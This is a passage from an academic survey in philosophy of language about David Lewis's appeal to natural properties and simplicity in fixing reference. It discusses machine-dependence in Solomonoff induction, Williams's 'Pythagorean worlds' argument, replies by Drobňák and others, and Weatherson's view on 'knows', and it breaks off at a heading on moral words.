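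The theorem also holds for contrived machines. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an example of how much a string's complexity can differ between two machines. The string records the results of a million coin tosses, so an ordinary universal computer almost certainly has no program for it much shorter than a million bits. A second computer prints the string when its input is 0. When its input starts with 1, it ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. It is still universal, since it can do everything the ordinary computer does with one extra bit of input, but the string's complexity on it is 1. One could build the definition of 'grue', or of the swapped extension of 'runs', into a computer in the same way.

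Most discussions of this problem concern prediction. Solomonoff proposed predicting how a sequence will continue by giving a higher prior probability to sequences that shorter programs can generate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains how Goodman's puzzle arises again here. On a "gruesome" universal machine, a string of zeros followed by ones is simpler than a string of zeros alone, so someone who relied on that machine might expect a one after seeing only zeros.

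The usual defence is that the choice of machine matters less as the data accumulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes this case and recommends putting all prior scientific knowledge in front of a short sequence, so that the predictor always has plenty of data. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) proves that a choice of language can outweigh any finite amount of data. These claims are compatible because enough data will correct for any given machine's peculiarities, but how much is enough depends on the machine, and for any finite body of data there is a machine that needs more.

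This defence fails for reference, where the data are facts about how people use sentences. Data change the odds between two hypotheses only if the hypotheses give the data different probabilities. The ordinary interpretation and the swapped one agree on every sentence, so the data never change the odds initially set by the choice of language. The same is true of plus and quus if they differ only on numbers too long for anyone to use.

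### Whether any machine is privileged

Perhaps some universal computers are more natural than others, in a sense that mathematicians could define. Müller looked for such a definition, starting from the idea that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. In his example, a rigged computer can imitate an ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary computer must read a million-bit string before it can imitate the rigged one.

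To make this precise, he considers a random walk among the universal computers. We start with one of them and feed it a random bit. If it then handles all further input as some other universal computer would have from the start, we move to that computer. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal computer, we take that one. Then we repeat the step. If the walk settled into spending a definite share of its time at each computer, that share would measure how natural the computer was. We could then average complexity over all computers, weighted by these shares, and the result wouldn't depend on where we started.

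Müller proved that no such pattern exists. He constructed an endless series of universal computers, each of which almost always leads to the next. The chance of leaving the series shrinks so fast that a walk entering it may never come back. He compares this to a computer virus that makes slightly altered copies of itself.

The walk does settle down for some restricted collections of computers, but then we have to choose the collection. We can turn any suitable collection into another, equally good one by applying a fixed, computable permutation to everything its computers print. Müller calls this permutation a renaming of the objects that the strings describe. He argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave at least this much ambiguity.

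This is very close to Putnam's argument. Permuting the objects changes none of the relevant facts about computation, just as it changes none of the truth values of sentences. But one language could still be privileged, because Müller's result concerns only what we can learn from the computers alone, and Lewis claims that the world contains further facts that favour one vocabulary.

Averaging over machines without looking for natural weights doesn't help. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor that spreads its confidence over all universal machines. Varying the weights gives the same set of priors as varying the choice of a single machine, so one has to choose weights instead of a machine.

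There is also some evidence that simple machines tend to give similar results. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes experiments that ran several models of computation and recorded how often each output appeared. For some of the models, the most frequent short strings were roughly the same. This supports Kolmogorov's expectation about reasonable machines, but it doesn't explain why reasonable machines should determine what words mean.

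In practice, theorists choose a machine and hold it fixed. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one "Schelling point" machine (an option people settle on because they expect others to settle on it), while writing programs in whatever language they like. Any shared machine is enough for comparing results, but not for a theory of reference. If everyone adopted Sandy's base language, 'rock' would refer to something different than if everyone adopted Cate's.

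*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This is closer to Lewis's proposal, because the physical world determines what counts as simple in both.

### Physics

Lewis's choice of physics has several advantages that Williams thinks any replacement should keep. It explains reference without using words like 'refers', and it favours no human language. It also predicts, for example, that a vague use of 'mass' will pick out rest mass. And Lewis chose it for reasons independent of reference, since he needed the same vocabulary to explain similarity and laws of nature.

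However, hardly anyone has any idea how to define ordinary things, such as Williams's examples of shoes, string and sealing wax, in terms of microphysics. It is also unclear whether such definitions exist, and whether they are finite. Even if they do exist, it is odd to measure the simplicity of a theory of language by writing it out in terms of quarks. Williams doubts that general relativity would be a simpler theory than population ecology just because its equations were shorter in that vocabulary. It is also strange to think that what the ancient Romans meant depended on how the things they referred to were related to charge and charm.

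He answers that we rarely have to choose between a theory in ecology and one in physics. When two theories are about the same subject, both have long definitions, and the extra length should roughly cancel. This is plausible for two interpretations of English, provided they share most of that length.

Even so, length may not be the right measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* report a claim by Verónica Gómez Sánchez that being in pain is more natural than some properties with strictly simpler definitions in fundamental terms. Sider also thinks something besides length must matter, such as whether a property appears in simple and powerful generalisations.

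Sider also gives a reason to measure simplicity in the most natural vocabulary. He thinks we should aim to believe truths in terms that match the structure of the world. If so, we should judge a theory's simplicity by how simple it is when stated in those terms. The philosophers Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne object that if naturalness were good in its own right, a false belief in natural terms should be better than a false belief in unnatural ones. But they would rather take a pill that gave them many false beliefs about phone numbers than one that gave them a single false belief about whether neutrinos have mass. This shows that naturalness doesn't make false beliefs better, though Sider could still hold that it makes true beliefs better.

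### Biology, or English

Allowing more properties into the base language could shorten the definitions. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer thinks biology describes natural properties as much as physics does. Similarities, causes and something like laws occur in geology and ecology too, so perhaps these sciences also discover perfectly natural properties. On this view, 'tree' might need only a short definition.

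Williams raises several problems for this. The sciences still don't provide vocabulary for artefacts or for most everyday verbs. If we admit biology, it is hard to see why we should exclude psychology, or even the study of meaning. But if 'believes' or 'refers' is in the base language, we are no longer explaining reference in other terms. More generally, adding vocabulary to the base language makes our words easier to define, but the definitions explain less. The proposal also raises a metaphysical problem, because many of Lewis's followers think that perfectly natural properties can vary independently of each other, but it seems impossible for two things to match in every physical respect while only one of them is alive.

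We could even write the definitions in English, as semantics textbooks mostly do already. Williams calls this "parochial" eligibility and uses it to find out what a base language has to do.

He objects, first, that choosing English is arbitrary, because nothing favors it over French, Mandarin, or English as it might have developed. English also contains 'refers' and 'true', so the explanation would be circular. And it would no longer explain why Newton's word 'mass' picked out rest mass, since we would learn only that 'mass' refers to mass.

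It would also give wrong answers. Suppose that French speakers use 'vert' for a range of shades slightly bluer than those English speakers call 'green'. If the properties with English names are magnets, 'vert' refers to the English range, and French speakers are wrong about the bluest shades they call 'vert'. If creatures in a remote world talk about things for which English has no words, favoring what English can name will distort what they mean. Finally, if a speaker can use a flexible English word like 'that' to pick out the permuted image of green, the image has a one-word English definition, and permuted interpretations become as eligible as the ordinary one.

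Williams thinks that a tidied version of English might avoid several of these problems, though not the arbitrariness, and he isn't sure that the arbitrariness is fatal. A definition that amounts to a list is a bad account of something that explains other facts, as chemical valence does. But if the truth conditions of people's sentences explain their behaviour, and the reference of their words explains nothing further, a list may be good enough for reference. This would be a considerable retreat from Lewis's position, because what words refer to would then depend on whose list we used.

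### Degrees without definitions

One could instead reject the need for a base language and take it as a basic fact that green is more natural than grue. This view fits the examples that make people believe in naturalness, few of which involve physics. It also allows that there may be no perfectly natural properties, only an endless series of more and more natural ones. And since it doesn't rely on definitions, Goodman's reversal can't occur.

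The cost appears when we compare whole interpretations, as with Williams's three interpretations of 'rock', 'tree' and 'human' that beat one another in a circle. Adding up numbers breaks the circle, but the order of naturalness doesn't tell us which numbers to add. Call the interpretations X, Y and Z, and let a lower number mean a more natural property. Both sets of numbers in the table below agree with the order that Williams describes:

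| Word | X | Y | Z | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| tree | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| human | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

With the numbers on the left, X is the correct interpretation, and with those on the right it is Y. So we would need basic facts about how much more natural one property is than another, and not just about which is more natural. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, point out that Lewis himself wanted to be able to ask whether one property was much more natural than another or only a little. For him, the lengths of definitions supplied that information. Without definitions, we have to take a numerical scale as basic, and Williams observes that the richer this structure is, the less attractive it is to leave it unexplained. He also asked whether a version of Arrow's theorem applies here. According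 to the theorem, no method of combining voters' rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Casper Hansen and Michael Morreau have since argued that a version does apply.

### Whether logical words must be natural too

Each of these proposals, apart from the last, also needs a stock of logical words for building definitions. The choice of these words can change the ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If the only connectives are 'and' and 'not', then 'A and B' takes one connective and 'not both A and B' takes two. But logicians can define both 'and' and 'not' with a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means 'not both'. With the stroke alone, 'not both A and B' takes one connective and 'A and B' takes three, because we have to write it as 'not both (not both A and B) and (not both A and B)'.

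Williams thinks the choice between such sets of connectives is purely conventional, and harmless where it doesn't affect the truth conditions of sentences. That seems right for permuted interpretations, since the definitions we have of them generally contain the ordinary definitions and so are longer whichever connectives we use. It is less reassuring if the definitions of two unrelated candidates differ in length by only one or two connectives.

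Sider argues that logical words need magnets too. He extends the sceptic's doubt about 'always' to 'everything', asking what ensures that it means everything and not something that behaves the same way in the sentences a person has used but bizarrely in new ones. He answers that the structure of the world favours some meanings for 'everything', just as it favours some meanings for 'green'. He therefore applies naturalness to words of every kind, including 'and' and 'something'.

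One could appeal, as in replies to Kripke, to an idealised speaker with a settled response to every sentence. Sud mentions another reply, that what counts is the most natural pattern of behaviour that roughly matches what the speaker does. On that reply, naturalness belongs to a way of acting, not to a meaning for 'everything'. He therefore looked for an argument that would work even if use settled the truth conditions of every sentence.

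Putnam's argument about the real numbers gives 'real number' an unnatural referent. Williams noticed that one could instead leave the predicate alone and apply Putnam's cut only to what 'something' and 'everything' range over. Every predicate then keeps exactly its ordinary meaning, so if we measure only the naturalness of predicates, this interpretation is as natural as the ordinary one.

Sud's own arguments are more general. In both, Sud treats 'something' as a rule that takes a property and returns a truth condition, namely the circumstances in which something has the property.

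In one of them, he assumes that there is a proposition *p* that our language can't express. This is plausible, since a language without 'knows' can't express the proposition that a certain person knows that grass is green, and ours presumably has gaps too. Everything has the property of being such that *p* if *p* is true, and nothing has it if *p* is false. No predicate of ours expresses this property, or we could use it to express *p*. The twisted 'something' works normally for every other property, but for this one it returns the circumstances in which monkeys fly. No sentence changes its truth condition, because only a sentence that attached 'something' to a predicate expressing this property could do so, and we have no such predicate. All names and predicates keep their ordinary referents, so neither the naturalness of predicates' referents nor a causal theory of names can exclude the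 twisted interpretation.

Someone might accept this result because they think the meaning of 'something' is just the part it plays in inferences. The twisted version supports all the same inferences, so on that view it has the same meaning. Sud replies that it would be arbitrary to treat logical words this way but not predicates. His other argument avoids this dispute because it applies to the predicates themselves.

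It uses a perfectly natural property that nothing in our world has or could have had. To see how there might be such a property, imagine people in a world without quarks, who have no word for the flavour 'up'. Suppose that only quarks can be up, and that nothing that isn't a quark could have been one. Then nothing in their world could have been up. We may be in the same position with other particles, which Sud calls shuarks, and their property of being shup.

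Some predicates apply to nothing in any possible situation. One example is 'is not identical to itself', treated here as a single word of the language. The twisted interpretation makes it refer to being shup. Sentences like 'Billy is not identical to himself' are still false in every situation, because names stand only for actual things and no actual thing could be shup. 'Something is not identical to itself' would be true wherever there were shup things, so Sud adjusts 'something' to treat being shup as if it were a property that nothing could have. He adjusts 'not' and 'or' to match, and proves that every sentence keeps its truth condition. The predicate now refers to a perfectly natural property, so a preference for natural predicates doesn't help exclude the twisted interpretation and may even favour it. To exclude it, we have to count the strangeness of the new 'something', 'not' and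 'or' against it.

Sud gives this construction only for a predicate that can't apply to anything. He believes other constructions would work for other predicates, but they would be more complicated. He has shown that a preference for natural predicates doesn't by itself settle the reference of every predicate.

Whether this affects Lewis depends on how we measure eligibility. On Williams's reconstruction, we also have to define what an interpretation assigns to 'something', and since Lewis's base language already contains the ordinary 'something', the ordinary meaning is as eligible as possible. The twisted one would need a long definition, if it has one at all. So a follower of Lewis can exclude Sud's interpretations without saying that logical words are natural. But then he has to justify putting the ordinary 'something' in the base language, and Lewis's notion of a natural property gives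 him no way to do so. Williams's justification is that being able to think without restriction matters to us, because wanting there to be no suffering at all is different from wanting there to be none in some region. This works against a restricted 'everything', which changes what people want, but not against Sud's twisted 'something', which leaves every truth condition the same. So one has to accept Sider's view or treat the choice as a convention.

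### How much fit a longer definition must buy

Lewis did not say precisely how to weigh eligibility against fit, which matters when a longer interpretation fits better. For example, an interpretation on which 'fish' excludes whales may be shorter than one on which it includes them, but it makes much of what people used to say about whales false.

If we measure both the length of a definition and its fit with what people say in bits, we can calculate how much better the fit must be to justify a longer definition. A string's algorithmic probability is the chance that a universal computer prints it when fed the results of coin tosses. Müller states the standard result that the string's complexity equals minus the logarithm of this probability, give or take a constant. Each extra bit of length therefore halves the prior probability. We can treat fit the same way if each interpretation comes with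 an estimate of how often speakers get things wrong, so that it gives a probability to what they say. By the ordinary rules of probability, a definition one bit longer is then worth having if it makes the record of what people say more than twice as probable.

Suppose speakers accept a true sentence nine times out of ten and a false one only once in ten. Each time someone calls a whale a fish, the interpretation that includes whales gains a factor of nine, or about 3.2 bits, over the one that excludes them. If the definition that includes whales is 20 bits longer, seven such remarks make up the difference. People made many more than seven, so "fish" would have included whales.

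But that calculation treats the remarks as independent, when they all came from one mistaken belief, that whales were built like other fish. If we count that as a single error, the shorter interpretation may again be the better one. So the answer depends largely on how we model people's mistakes, which the choice of unit doesn't settle. An interpretationist needs a theory of how people come to be wrong, similar to what Jared Warren needed to separate a person's real dispositions from interference.

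Measuring definitions in bits also takes the size of the vocabulary into account. If a base language has 32 words and we treat them all alike, each word in a definition takes 5 bits. If it has 65,536, as a large dictionary of English might, each word takes 16. The larger vocabulary makes definitions shorter in words but not always in bits, so adding a new predicate for every complicated property no longer guarantees a shorter definition. The trick can still work, however, because a code can give its shortest signals to whatever words its designer prefers, as Müller's rigged computer did with the million-bit string.

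If use favours one interpretation, enough of it will outweigh the choice of code. With the numbers above, if changing the machine added 300 bits to that interpretation, about 95 independent remarks would make up for it. But remarks about Billy and the Taj Mahal favour neither interpretation, so if a machine made the swapped interpretation even one bit shorter than the other, the swapped one would win no matter how many such remarks people made.

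## Whether the simplest interpretation is the intended one

Suppose Lewis is right that we should write definitions in the vocabulary of a finished physics. His view then gives words the right referents only if the ordinary interpretation has the shortest definitions of any that fits how people use their language. Williams argues that nothing in Lewis's account guarantees this. He thinks that in some worlds very like ours, an interpretation on which people's words refer to numbers would have shorter definitions.

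### The missing guarantee

Every definition we have of a permuted extension contains the ordinary definition and adds something to it. This is a good answer to a sceptic who claims that a permuted interpretation is just as good as the ordinary one, since the sceptic then has to find a shorter definition. But Lewis wanted to show that reference is determinate, which requires that no permuted interpretation has an equally short definition, including one that nobody has thought of. He has no proof of this, and a routine search wouldn't supply one. Computer scientists have proved that no program can find, for every string, the shortest program that prints it, and there is no reason to expect that definitions in physics are easier to shorten.

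Symmetrical worlds are the clearest threat to the claim that the simplest interpretation is the intended one. In the circle where rocks, trees and humans alternate, for example, the shifted interpretation is as short as the ordinary one. John Hawthorne challenged Williams with cases like this at a workshop on his article, and later published a commentary on it, *Craziness and metasemantics* (2007).

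Williams thinks that Lewis can exclude many of these rivals by counting the complexity of every word's meaning, not only that of the predicates. The meaning of 'I', for example, is a rule that takes each occasion of speech to whoever is speaking. On the rival interpretation of the circle, the rule must instead pick out the thing just to the speaker's right. (A human who says 'I am human' then refers to a rock, and the sentence is true because 'human' applies to rocks.) The definition of this rule must define the speaker and then add a clause about the neighbour, so the rival is slightly more complex and loses.

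The same answer doesn't work for the complex numbers. If we swap the two square roots of −1 throughout mathematics, every equation stays true, and neither root is connected with an occasion of speech in a way that could favor one interpretation. Williams accepts that this problem remains. Hawthorne also had an argument that doesn't rely on symmetry and so threatens the reference of words in the actual world. Williams believes his answer covers that argument too, but he only sketches how. The answer also shares a weakness with Lewis's original reply, because it compares the rival's known definition with the ordinary one and doesn't show that the rival has no shorter definition.

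### Words that refer to numbers

Interpretations built on Henkin's recipe pose a more serious problem because the recipe starts from a consistent list of sentences rather than from the ordinary interpretation. It even works for theories that arguably have no intended interpretation, such as arithmetic plus the denial of a truth that arithmetic can't prove. So we can't argue that a description of such an interpretation must contain a description of the ordinary one.

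The extensions in a Henkin model look disorderly, but the ordinary extensions of 'human' and 'table' need enormous definitions in terms of quarks, and at first nobody knows which set of definitions is longer. Williams's argument is meant to show that the Henkin model's definitions are shorter, which would make the unintended interpretation the simpler one.

He starts with the platitudes that global descriptivists take as their data. Suppose they don't imply that there are infinitely many things. (If ours do, we can consider a more cautious community.) Then for some number *n* we can add the sentence 'there are exactly *n* things' without contradiction, and Henkin's recipe gives an interpretation with *n* things in its domain. Any objects will do, so we can use the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1.

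Since the number of objects, *n*, is finite, we can define each predicate by a list, such as 'it is 4 or it is 17 or it is 20'. The list for a one-place predicate has at most *n* entries, and the list for a two-place relation has at most *n* × *n*. The lists for the whole vocabulary together contain a finite number of connectives, which Williams calls *m*. The shortest definition of the interpretation therefore has at most *m* connectives, and it may have fewer.

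This ceiling doesn't depend on microphysics, because people in any world that matches ours at the level of people and tables will accept the same platitudes, and the same lists of numbers will make those platitudes true.

The length of the ordinary interpretation depends on microphysics. Suppose that quarks are the smallest things in our world, and that another world duplicates ours from the quarks up, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles, the subquarks. For Lewis, perfectly natural properties are found only at the lowest level, so in that world they belong to subquarks. To define 'human' there, we have to replace every mention of quarks with something about subquarks, which makes the definition longer. We can then imagine a world with another layer below that one, and so on without limit.

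At some depth, therefore, the ordinary interpretation has more than *m* connectives. The numerical one fits the platitudes equally well and is shorter, so it is better by Lewis's standard. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean, recalling the ancient Greek school that held that all things are numbers.

If every predicate has one place, the lists of numbers take at most about *k* × *n* connectives, where *k* is the number of predicates. The ordinary definitions take *k* × *L*, where *L* is their average length, so the numerical interpretation is certain to be simpler once *L* is greater than *n*. The table below uses invented figures: a thousand predicates, a million numbers, ordinary definitions that average 1,000 connectives when quarks are basic, and a threefold increase in length with every new layer.

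| Layers below the quarks | Average ordinary definition (*L*) | All ordinary definitions (*k* × *L*) | Ceiling for the lists (*k* × *n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 3 | 27,000 | 27 million | 1 billion |
| 6 | 729,000 | 729 million | 1 billion |
| 7 | 2,187,000 | 2.187 billion | 1 billion |

With these figures, people's words refer to people and tables if there are at most six layers below the quarks, but with a seventh, the numerical interpretation is shorter. The size of the vocabulary makes no difference, since *k* appears on both sides. Real figures would be much larger. Our platitudes imply that there are billions of people, so *n* would have to be at least that large, but 1,000 connectives is surely also far too few to define 'human' in terms of quarks.

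Putnam's arguments would leave it open whether 'Billy' refers to Billy or something else, but in a Pythagorean world, Lewis's standard implies that it doesn't refer to Billy. Williams claims only that the numerical interpretation is shorter than every sensible one, not that it is the shortest of all, so whichever interpretation is shortest will be wildly unintended.

The argument also applies to more complex languages. If the platitudes include claims about what is possible, the model needs stand-ins for possible situations, and each predicate needs a list for each situation. These lists are still finite if finitely many situations are enough and the platitudes leave open whether there could have been more than a certain number of things.

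### Three consequences

Most philosophers accept that hidden structure can affect what words refer to. In an example of Putnam's, a distant planet has lakes full of a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, and the people there refer to that liquid when they say 'water'. Williams thinks Pythagorean worlds are different. The people in them live among the same kinds of things as we do and behave as we do, and he writes that it "beggars belief" that particles too small to affect anything they could notice would stop them from ever talking about those things.

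A second consequence is that our own world may be Pythagorean. Both *m* and the length of the ordinary definitions are enormous, and Williams sees no reason to think that *m* is larger.

Third, even if our world isn't Pythagorean, we don't know that it isn't. Schaffer has argued that we have no reason to believe there is a lowest level of matter, let alone that physicists have reached it. One reason to reject Putnam's conclusion was that people know what their words refer to. If Lewis's account is right, they would have to know how the two lengths compare before they could know this.

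The fact that 'Billy' plainly refers to a person doesn't seem enough to show that our world isn't Pythagorean. If it were, we could discover a limit on how many layers of matter there are below the quarks by reflecting on the name 'Billy', which is hard to believe. Lewis reasoned in a similar way when he inferred from the absurdity of Putnam's conclusion that there must be some constraint on reference, but his inference had no such consequence for physics.

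### The same terms for both interpretations

Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, rejects the claim that the numerical interpretation has the same length in every world. Williams shows only that it *fits* equally well in every world. Fit depends on which numbers go with which words, while length depends on how we define the numbers. For Lewis, every definition has to end in the perfectly natural properties, which belong to physics. Drobňák argues that if the numerical interpretation has no such definition, it has no degree of naturalness and can't compete with other interpretations. He compares it to a theory that explains consciousness by a divine spark in the soul, which doesn't compete with neuroscientists' theories at all.

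Perhaps arithmetic, like physics, has perfectly natural properties. Drobňák thinks that we would then be counting in different units. Suppose the numerical interpretation takes 2,000 connectives in arithmetical terms and the ordinary one takes 2,500 in physical terms. Calling the first more natural because its number is smaller would be like ranking two high jumpers when the judges measured one in centimetres and the other in inches. Nobody has proposed a way to convert between the units, and Drobňák doubts that anyone can find one that isn't arbitrary.

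He concludes that we should compare interpretations only when they are defined in terms of the same fundamental properties. The numerical interpretation therefore has to define numbers in physical terms, and he suggests defining each number by its role in a larger theory that also mentions physical things. Such a definition has to include the definitions of all those things, so he expects it to be several times longer than an average ordinary definition. Every predicate needs such definitions on the numerical interpretation, but only some do on the ordinary one, so the ordinary one is probably shorter.

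Drobňák is right that constant fit doesn't imply constant length. Williams also has to assume, as he does in a footnote, that arithmetical vocabulary has a finite definition in perfectly natural terms that is the same in every world. But this assumption isn't hard to defend. Lewis takes properties to be classes, and mathematicians can construct numbers from classes with logical words and a word for membership. If he allows that word in the base language, the definitions of numbers don't refer to physical things, so they don't grow when we add a layer of particles.

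More importantly, Williams doesn't need numbers. Suppose that somewhere remote in each of the deeper worlds, *n* of the smallest particles stand in a line, and that standing next in the line is a perfectly natural relation. We can describe the first particle, the second and so on in terms of that world's physics, and these descriptions stay the same length however many layers separate the particles from the people. An interpretation that assigns these particles to people's words meets Drobňák's condition, and its length has an upper limit. In a deep enough world, it is therefore shorter than the ordinary interpretation. 'Billy' would then refer to a particle, which is hardly more plausible than its referring to a number.

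Drobňák also suggests that language serves mainly to represent the world around us, so an interpretation on which it represents something else misses the point. This seems true, but it is a separate constraint on reference, closer to the causal one, and it doesn't follow from Lewis's measure of length.

### Two objections from the workshop

Timothy Bays, who also commented on Williams's article, pointed out that the platitudes have to be compatible with there being only finitely many things, but anyone who builds a model out of numbers accepts arithmetic and so believes in infinitely many things. Williams concedes that this limits the argument. People who reject arithmetic can't build the model, and people who accept it have a total theory too rich for the model to satisfy. So perhaps nobody can use the argument to show that their own words refer to numbers. But two people who accept arithmetic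 can still apply it to a third person who has no opinion about whether there are infinitely many things.

This concession matters because 'there is no largest number' is as obvious as most platitudes, and an argument that applied only to people with no view on the matter wouldn't show that our own world might be Pythagorean. But Williams may have conceded too much. In another footnote, he mentions the logician Paul Bernays's result that one can define a Henkin model within arithmetic. Roughly, we go through all the sentences of the language in a fixed order and keep each one that is consistent with the platitudes and with those already kept. 'Dog' then applies to a number if the finished collection contains the sentence that applies 'dog' to that number's name. This definition is finite even if the model is infinite, as long as the platitudes are consistent and there is a finite rule for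 listing them. Its length doesn't depend on physics, so there is a ceiling for our language too.

This version of the rival is close to memorising the data, since its definitions contain the platitudes themselves plus a fixed recipe. They therefore get longer as we add platitudes. The ordinary interpretation's definitions usually don't, because new platitudes mostly reuse old words. Adding platitudes would therefore help the ordinary interpretation, but for any finite list there is some depth at which it still loses.

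Hawthorne questioned whether the deeper worlds are possible as Williams describes them. If being a quark is perfectly natural, it is odd to suppose it would be less natural in a world where quarks had parts. Lewis thought a property's degree of naturalness couldn't vary between worlds. Dorr and Hawthorne think that if electrons are in fact simple, the claim that they are simple is as good a candidate for a necessary truth as the claim that hydrogen atoms aren't. Williams replies that we can call the particles in the other worlds something else. Strictly speaking, the people there don't have the property of being human, but the argument requires only that they have a property that plays the same role and whose definition gets longer from world to world. In any case, Hawthorne's point doesn't affect the worry about our own world, which depends on how many layers there actually are.

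### Higher-level properties and richer data

Williams thinks the assumption most worth questioning is that perfectly natural properties exist only at the lowest level. The argument needs the definition of 'human' to get longer as layers of particles are added, but the definition can stop at cells or organisms if some of their properties are perfectly natural too. This view requires many more basic properties. It may also make the world vague, since higher-level properties tend to have borderline cases, and philosophers dispute whether a vague world is a coherent idea. Williams finds it embarrassing to need such a commitment to solve a local problem about meaning, though the commitment is easier to accept for someone like Schaffer, who already believes in such properties because of their role in causes and laws.

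Another option is to judge the reference relation as a whole. Dorr and Hawthorne cite Sider's suggestion that referents tend to be natural because the reference relation itself has to be natural (they also point to Hawthorne's commentary for comparison). A list that pairs words with numbers doesn't look like a natural relation. If reference had one definition covering all words, that definition would also be much shorter than a thousand separate ones. But in a base language of physics, it too would get longer with every layer, so the interpretation that assigns numbers would still end up simpler, only later.

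A better reply may be to change the data. Williams directs his argument at global descriptivism and leaves open whether it also works against Lewis's theory of conventions. Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, as Schwarz does in *Lewis on magnetism*, that global descriptivism was only a useful heuristic for Lewis. Weatherson also points out that neither Bays nor Hawthorne objected to Williams starting from it.

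On the theory of conventions, an interpretation has to make 'it's raining' true in exactly the situations in which people conventionally use it, those in which it is raining. If 'raining' applies to numbers, the rule for which numbers it applies to in each possible situation has to separate the situations with rain from those without. Stating that rule in physical terms takes something like a definition of rain, which gets longer with each new layer just as the ordinary definition does. A fixed list no longer works, so Williams's argument no longer has a fixed limit on the length of the deviant interpretation. This removes his reason for thinking that the ordinary interpretation must be longer than the deviant one at some depth, though it doesn't prove that the ordinary interpretation is the shortest.

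However, the theory of conventions takes for granted what people believe, and a similar problem can arise for beliefs. Williams points out that global descriptivism would suit philosophers who think that beliefs are sentences in an inner language. The total theory would then be the set of sentences a person believes, and interpretations on which those sentences are about numbers would again be candidates.

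### Definitions that may never end

All of this assumes that ordinary properties have finite definitions in the vocabulary of physics. Williams grants this for the sake of argument, and Drobňák takes it as a starting point. Sider had doubted it, and his doubt is more serious when the rival interpretation is a list of numbers. A definition of 'human' has to cover every possible arrangement of particles that makes up a human. If particles can shift by any distance, there are infinitely many such arrangements, and perhaps no finite formula captures them all. In that case, the ordinary interpretation is infinitely long while the numerical one has at most *m* connectives, so our world is Pythagorean even if there is nothing below the quarks. Williams suspects that whatever solves the puzzle about Pythagorean worlds will also solve this problem.

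Dorr and Hawthorne think it would be in the spirit of Lewis's view to measure a definition's length by the number of states in the smallest Turing machine (an idealised computer) that prints it, so that a long but regular definition can still count as simple. This measure could extend to endless definitions, since a finite machine can go on printing for ever. 'Green' could then be simpler than 'grue' even if both had only endless definitions. But defining 'human' this way requires a finite procedure that generates all the arrangements that count as human, and nobody knows whether there is one. Such a procedure would also draw a sharp line where the ordinary word is vague.

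Properties that involve a particular place or person, such as Dorr and Hawthorne's example of living in Oxford, cause a different problem. There could be another city exactly like Oxford, so it isn't clear that any description in general terms would define the property. We could add names to the base language, but that would make too many definitions short. Suppose that any things whatever make up a further thing, and that one object is, in every possible world, made up of all and only the grue things there. If that object had a name, we could define 'grue' in a few symbols. To prevent this, we would have to allow names only for natural objects, but Lewis's distinction between natural and unnatural applies only to properties.

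### A simpler meaning that fits worse

In a Pythagorean world, the wrong interpretation fits the platitudes perfectly. Lewis's view can also go wrong when the simpler interpretation fits *less* well than the ordinary one, because he weighs simplicity against fit. Dorr and Hawthorne mention an example involving a newly introduced word. If exactly one property does everything a theory says about the word's referent, but another property comes close and is far more natural, the word might refer to the second property. The theory would then be false even though something fits it perfectly.

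Weatherson defended a result of this kind for the word 'knows' in *What Good Are Counterexamples?* (2003). Many philosophers used to think that to know something is to have a justified true belief. Two cases that Edmund Gettier published in 1963 seem to refute this, as does an older example of Bertrand Russell's. Someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. She has good reason to trust the clock and her belief is true, but most people say that she doesn't know what time it is. Philosophers have since proposed many complicated definitions to match such judgements. Weatherson suggests that they may have been wrong to try. Justified true belief is a simple property that matches most of our use of 'knows', so perhaps the word does refer to it, and the person looking at the clock does know the time.

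This seems less strange given the earlier case of whales and fish, where simplicity also counted against something people regularly said. But people who called whales fish were wrong about how whales are built, whereas people who deny that the person looking at the clock knows the time aren't missing any fact about her or the clock. Their judgement seems good evidence of what they mean by 'knows'. Weatherson can reply that people's judgements about cases are often unreliable, especially where respecting them would mean replacing a simple, successful theory with a complicated one. But without an independent reason to think the judgements are mistaken, this reply relies on the preference for simplicity that is in dispute.

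It also isn't obvious that justified true belief is a more natural property than knowledge. Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that knowledge is a state of mind in its own right and can't be analysed as belief plus further conditions. Nobody can define either property in the vocabulary of physics and compare the lengths of the definitions. The claim that justified true belief is simpler rests on its short definition in English, which is a poor base language for this comparison.

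We can avoid this result by using naturalness only to break ties. 'Knows' would then refer to whatever best matches people's judgements, however complicated it is. But this weaker version doesn't rule out interpreting words as referring to numbers. If the data are just the platitudes, the numerical interpretation makes all of them true, so it ties with the ordinary one and length decides between them. Even a tie-breaking version therefore needs richer data, such as the circumstances in which people use each sentence.

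## Whether moral words have natural referents

Many people dislike Weatherson's suggestion about 'knows' because it implies that speakers regularly misapply the word. But a theory of reference for moral words has to allow for frequent misapplication. Earlier communities held views about slavery and revenge that now seem badly wrong, and we think they were wrong about what is right, rather than correct about something else they called 'right'. If rightness were a highly natural property, and words tended to refer to such properties, that would explain how a whole community could talk about rightness while making so many mistakes about it.

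The word 'natural' has a second use in ethics, where a naturalist thinks that moral properties are of the kind scientists study. Being grue is natural in that sense, since scientists can study colours and dates, but very unnatural in Lewis's. Below, 'natural' has Lewis's sense and 'naturalist' has the ethical one.

### Moral Twin Earth

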